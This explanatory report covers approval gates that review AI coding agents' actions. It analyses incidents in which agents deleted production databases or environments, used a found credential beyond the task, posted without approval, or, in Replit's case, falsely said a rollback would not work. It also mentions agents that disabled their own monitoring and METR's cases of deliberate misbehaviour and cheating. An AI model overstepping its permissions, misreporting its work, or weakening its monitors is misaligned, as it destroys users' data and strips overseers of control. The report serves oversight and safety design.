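Auto mode comes close to this. It allows some tools by fixed rule, and Anthropic has added "hard denies", which are actions the reviewer should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. However, the reviewing model still has to recognise that an action is forbidden, so a hard deny is less firm than a network filter that refuses the connection.

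Codex uses firmer limits. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, turning on the reviewer replaces only the person who answers approval requests and leaves the sandbox and the approval policy unchanged. The reviewer never checks actions that stay inside the sandbox, so the arrangement still depends on where the organisation sets the sandbox's boundary.

Other designs ask the model a narrower question. *ToolFence* (2026) labels each detail of a tool call by its origin: the user's request, a named tool or the agent's model. The reviewing model treats a detail from a tool as authorised only if the user asked the agent to get it from that tool. If Dana says "send last week's scan to Dr Lind at the address in our address book", her request authorises an address from the address book but not Dr Bassi's address from an email. CAPER instead runs the command in isolation first and gives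 its reviewer a report of the command's actual effects.

Yan built a system that uses a model even less. The model labels each tool once, by type of action, sensitivity of the data and whether the effects reach outsiders. Fixed rules then allow each call, block it or refer it to the user, and the strictest applicable rule takes priority. If a label is missing or doubtful, the user decides. The gate is therefore predictable, but it can't distinguish a harmless use of a tool from a harmful one. The clinic's mail tool would have the same labels whether it sent a scan to Dr Lind or to a stranger.

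For Mr Okafor's scan, the clinic could use fixed checks to compare the file and recipient with his consent form and to confirm Dana's role. A model could then judge whether Dana's request covers this email, with a standing instruction that limits the agent to the patient and files she has named. If Dana wrote only "send Mr Okafor's scan to Dr Lind", the model should ask her which of the two scans she means ("March or last week?") rather than choose one, and ask for permission separately. In Pochampally's tests, the agent acted on a plain "yes" after 97.5% of simple permission questions, but after only 75% of permission questions that also asked for information.

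## Incidents in which a gate was missing, too broad or passed over

Public accounts of five incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 are detailed enough to work out which check failed. This is harder in a real deployment than in a research test, because nobody has decided in advance which actions the gate should stop, and the user and the suppliers often disagree about why an agent caused damage.

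### A freeze that no software enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. During a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it ran commands that deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

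Lemkin had authorised the agent to build the app, then withdrew permission for changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze was weak because it existed only as text for the model to follow. The agent also didn't need a special credential to reach the live data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time. SaaStr admits it had assumed the databases were separate.

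The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). UT Austin, which uses the case in its teaching, lists two more missing checks. Nobody saw the exact change before it ran, and the only record of what happened was the agent's own account.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The company began separating development databases from production ones that weekend, and NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

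Separate databases protect the data even if an agent ignores a freeze. Replit's documentation says the agent can now read a copy of the production database but can't modify the original. It can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any that could remove data, such as deleting a column, and the user's approval is the last check before they take effect.

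### Permissions broader than the job

PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments, lost its production database on Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database). Its founder, Crane, gives this account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Using a Railway token it found in an unrelated file, the agent deleted the volume with a single request, along with the production database and backups stored on it.

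Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete data. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane says that both Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own prohibited destructive actions. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards was about git, a version-control program for code, so it applied to databases only by analogy. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though Crane calls this one a confession.

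Crane wrote the post roughly a day after the deletion, when the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. That Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the database, so the loss Crane describes was temporary.

Railway disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Crane is still partly right, because apart from OAuth, the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing domains in the production environment might therefore have been able to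 delete the production database.

As a safeguard, Railway's dashboard kept a deleted volume for 48 hours in case the customer wanted it back, but the agent used the API (the interface that other programs use), which deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself. The delay gives someone time to notice and undo a deletion, but Railway still accepts the request without such a step.

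An overly broad permission also contributed to a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

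Amazon blames the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI, and says a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the problem. It also rejects the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

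Both accounts describe a role that allowed too much, so whether the cause is called "user error" or "AI" makes little difference to which check needed fixing. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but an organisation that gives an engineer a broad role relies on the engineer to use it sparingly, and an agent using that role may not show the same restraint. Amazon's statement doesn't include the engineer's instruction to Kiro, so outsiders can't judge whether rebuilding the environment was a reasonable interpretation of it. Amazon has since required peer review, a form of two-person approval, for access to production systems.

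### A command whose target had changed

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. The agent worked with Terraform, which creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to create duplicates.

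Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, describes what followed:

1. Grigorev stopped Terraform and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. The agent began to remove them with AWS's own command-line tool.
2. Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer and pointed it out to the agent, so that the agent could compare the two sets of infrastructure.
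3. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly.
5. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let the command run. It deleted everything in the old file.

The platform lost its servers, its network and a database with two and a half years of students' work, including one table of 1,943,200 rows. The automatic backups disappeared too. AWS's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev upgraded to a faster level of support, which added about 10% to the monthly bill.

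This was a particularly damaging case of the time-of-check fault. The state file's contents determined what Terraform's "destroy" command would delete, and they had changed. The command would have done much less harm with the file Grigorev had in mind. Grigorev could have caught the error by reading a list of what would be deleted, but had let the agent both prepare and run Terraform's plans.

Grigorev takes the blame. The agent had earlier given him good advice, to keep the two projects separate, but he rejected it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Anthropic had not responded to Nolan's request for comment when *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) appeared.

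Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands personally. The database has deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, as well as backups outside Terraform's control. A program restores the latest backup every night to confirm that it works.

### Advice that went to the wrong audience

In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was supposed to receive the answer. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours some staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

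Meta confirmed the incident to The Information, which first reported it, but said "no user data was mishandled". A spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question and that the answer was labeled as automated. Clayton also said the exposure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had done further checks.

Clayton's argument is largely right about the data. The post by itself didn't give anyone access, and a person could have posted the same bad advice. A check on the employee's change would have prevented the exposure no matter who wrote the advice, particularly if it had covered who may widen access to user data. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) adds that, according to a Meta employee, other security problems contributed to the incident's severity.

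But posting was still an action, and the engineer had authorised only an analysis. A gate that covers commands and file changes but exempts messages as harmless would have let this post through. The public accounts don't make clear whether Meta's software was supposed to ask for approval and failed to, or never required it. Meta has ended the exposure but has not mentioned any new check in its statements.

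### The checks that failed

| Incident | Authorised by the user | Credential used | Existing check | Fault in the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an app, then no changes | Development access that also reached live data | Written instructions | Missing: no software enforced the freeze |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Certain changes, not described publicly | An engineer's role | Role check, and Kiro's default request for approval | Too broad: the role allowed more than expected, and no second person had to agree |
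| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deleting duplicates | Grigorev's access to AWS | Grigorev watched the agent's messages | Out of date: the command's targets had changed |
| Meta, March 2026 | An analysis for one engineer | Ability to post on the forum | Unclear | Missing or passed over: the agent posted without approval |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A task in the staging environment | A token for web domains with access to the whole account | Written rules, and a 48-hour delay in the dashboard | Too broad: the token allowed deletion, and the delay didn't cover the API |

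None of these incidents involved an attacker, and better authentication wouldn't have prevented any of them. In the three that destroyed data, somebody first believed the data was permanently lost. Replit's rollback worked, AWS had a hidden copy, and Railway kept disaster backups at another site. The owners were lucky that these copies existed, because no gate had protected their data.

### Faults that recur

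Published collections suggest that these faults are common among reported incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents and assigns each a root cause. It attributes 27 to unchecked authority, 27 to agents overreaching in pursuit of a goal, and 25 to acting on the wrong target. These 79 incidents make up about 40% of the catalogue, and none involved planted instructions.

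An agent's disregard for an explicit rule, such as a code freeze, was the root cause of only eight incidents. That seems low given how much attention Replit's deletion received, but assigning each incident a single root cause can hide a second fault. Lemkin's data would have survived if either the agent had obeyed the freeze or Replit had kept the databases apart, yet a count by root cause includes only one of these faults. One of the catalogue's authors checked the root causes of 30 random incidents and agreed with every label, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10% across the catalogue.

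Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026, including 92 safety failures with no adversary. They compared these records with the agent security benchmark InjecAgent and found that an attacker triggers all 1,054 of its cases. A gate could do very well on such a benchmark without being tested on a problem like Grigorev's.

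In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents had misread routine instructions as permission to weaken a safeguard, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Why the collections give no rates

The number of incidents in a collection depends on at least three things:

recorded incidents = agent actions × rate of harm × chance that someone records the harm

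The collections count reported incidents, but not how many actions agents took or what share of harmful ones people reported. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold increase per month. If agents took three and a half times as many actions in 2026, and people became twice as likely to report harm, the count would rise that much even if agents were no more dangerous than before. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. The difference may mean that overreach has become a larger problem, or that people are now more likely to report it.

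Reporting is mostly voluntary, so companies that disclose more look worse. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 24 came from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't measure how often each company's agents misbehave. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

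Companies have some control over whether an incident counts as an AI incident. Nolan reports that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of outages in early 2026. According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that one was unrelated to AI. An incident collection based on the original documents would include more AI incidents than one based on the edited version.

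Striking cases are also more likely to be included in a collection. METR judged more than 100 solutions from its own tests to be cheating, but included only the 18 incidents it found most interesting. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses conversations that users posted publicly, and people rarely post a conversation in which an agent asked for permission.

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues similarly warn against reading this percentage as the risk of using an agent, because many of the other records are researchers' demonstrations. Publishing more demonstrations would lower the percentage even if agents caused just as much harm.

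A gate may be missing without causing a recorded incident. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approvals while their computers held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents deleted tables from those databases. The developers had made these tables as temporary ones and intended to rebuild them, so the deletions were authorised and harmless, and the organisation didn't treat them as security incidents. But there was no independent check to stop the agents from deleting something valuable.

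Incident collections can also contain mistakes. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", but Lemkin recovered the data.

### Actions that a gate prevented

Successful blocks are rarely reported, but Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. One was the attempt to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a long-running agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. After each block, the agent found a safer method or consulted the user.

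In the third case, a gate caught an excessive permission before anyone could use it. PocketOS's token and the AWS engineer's role also had excessive permissions, but these were discovered only after the damage. Checking permissions when someone creates a credential may therefore prevent harm that later checks would have to catch one action at a time.

Three examples don't provide a success rate, especially when the gate's maker chose them. Anthropic doesn't report how many similar actions auto mode allowed in the same period. An organisation could estimate this number for its own agents by logging every decision its gate makes and having people review a random sample of the actions it allowed. A log of blocked actions alone would leave out the gate's misses, some of which may draw as little notice as the deletion of the two tables.
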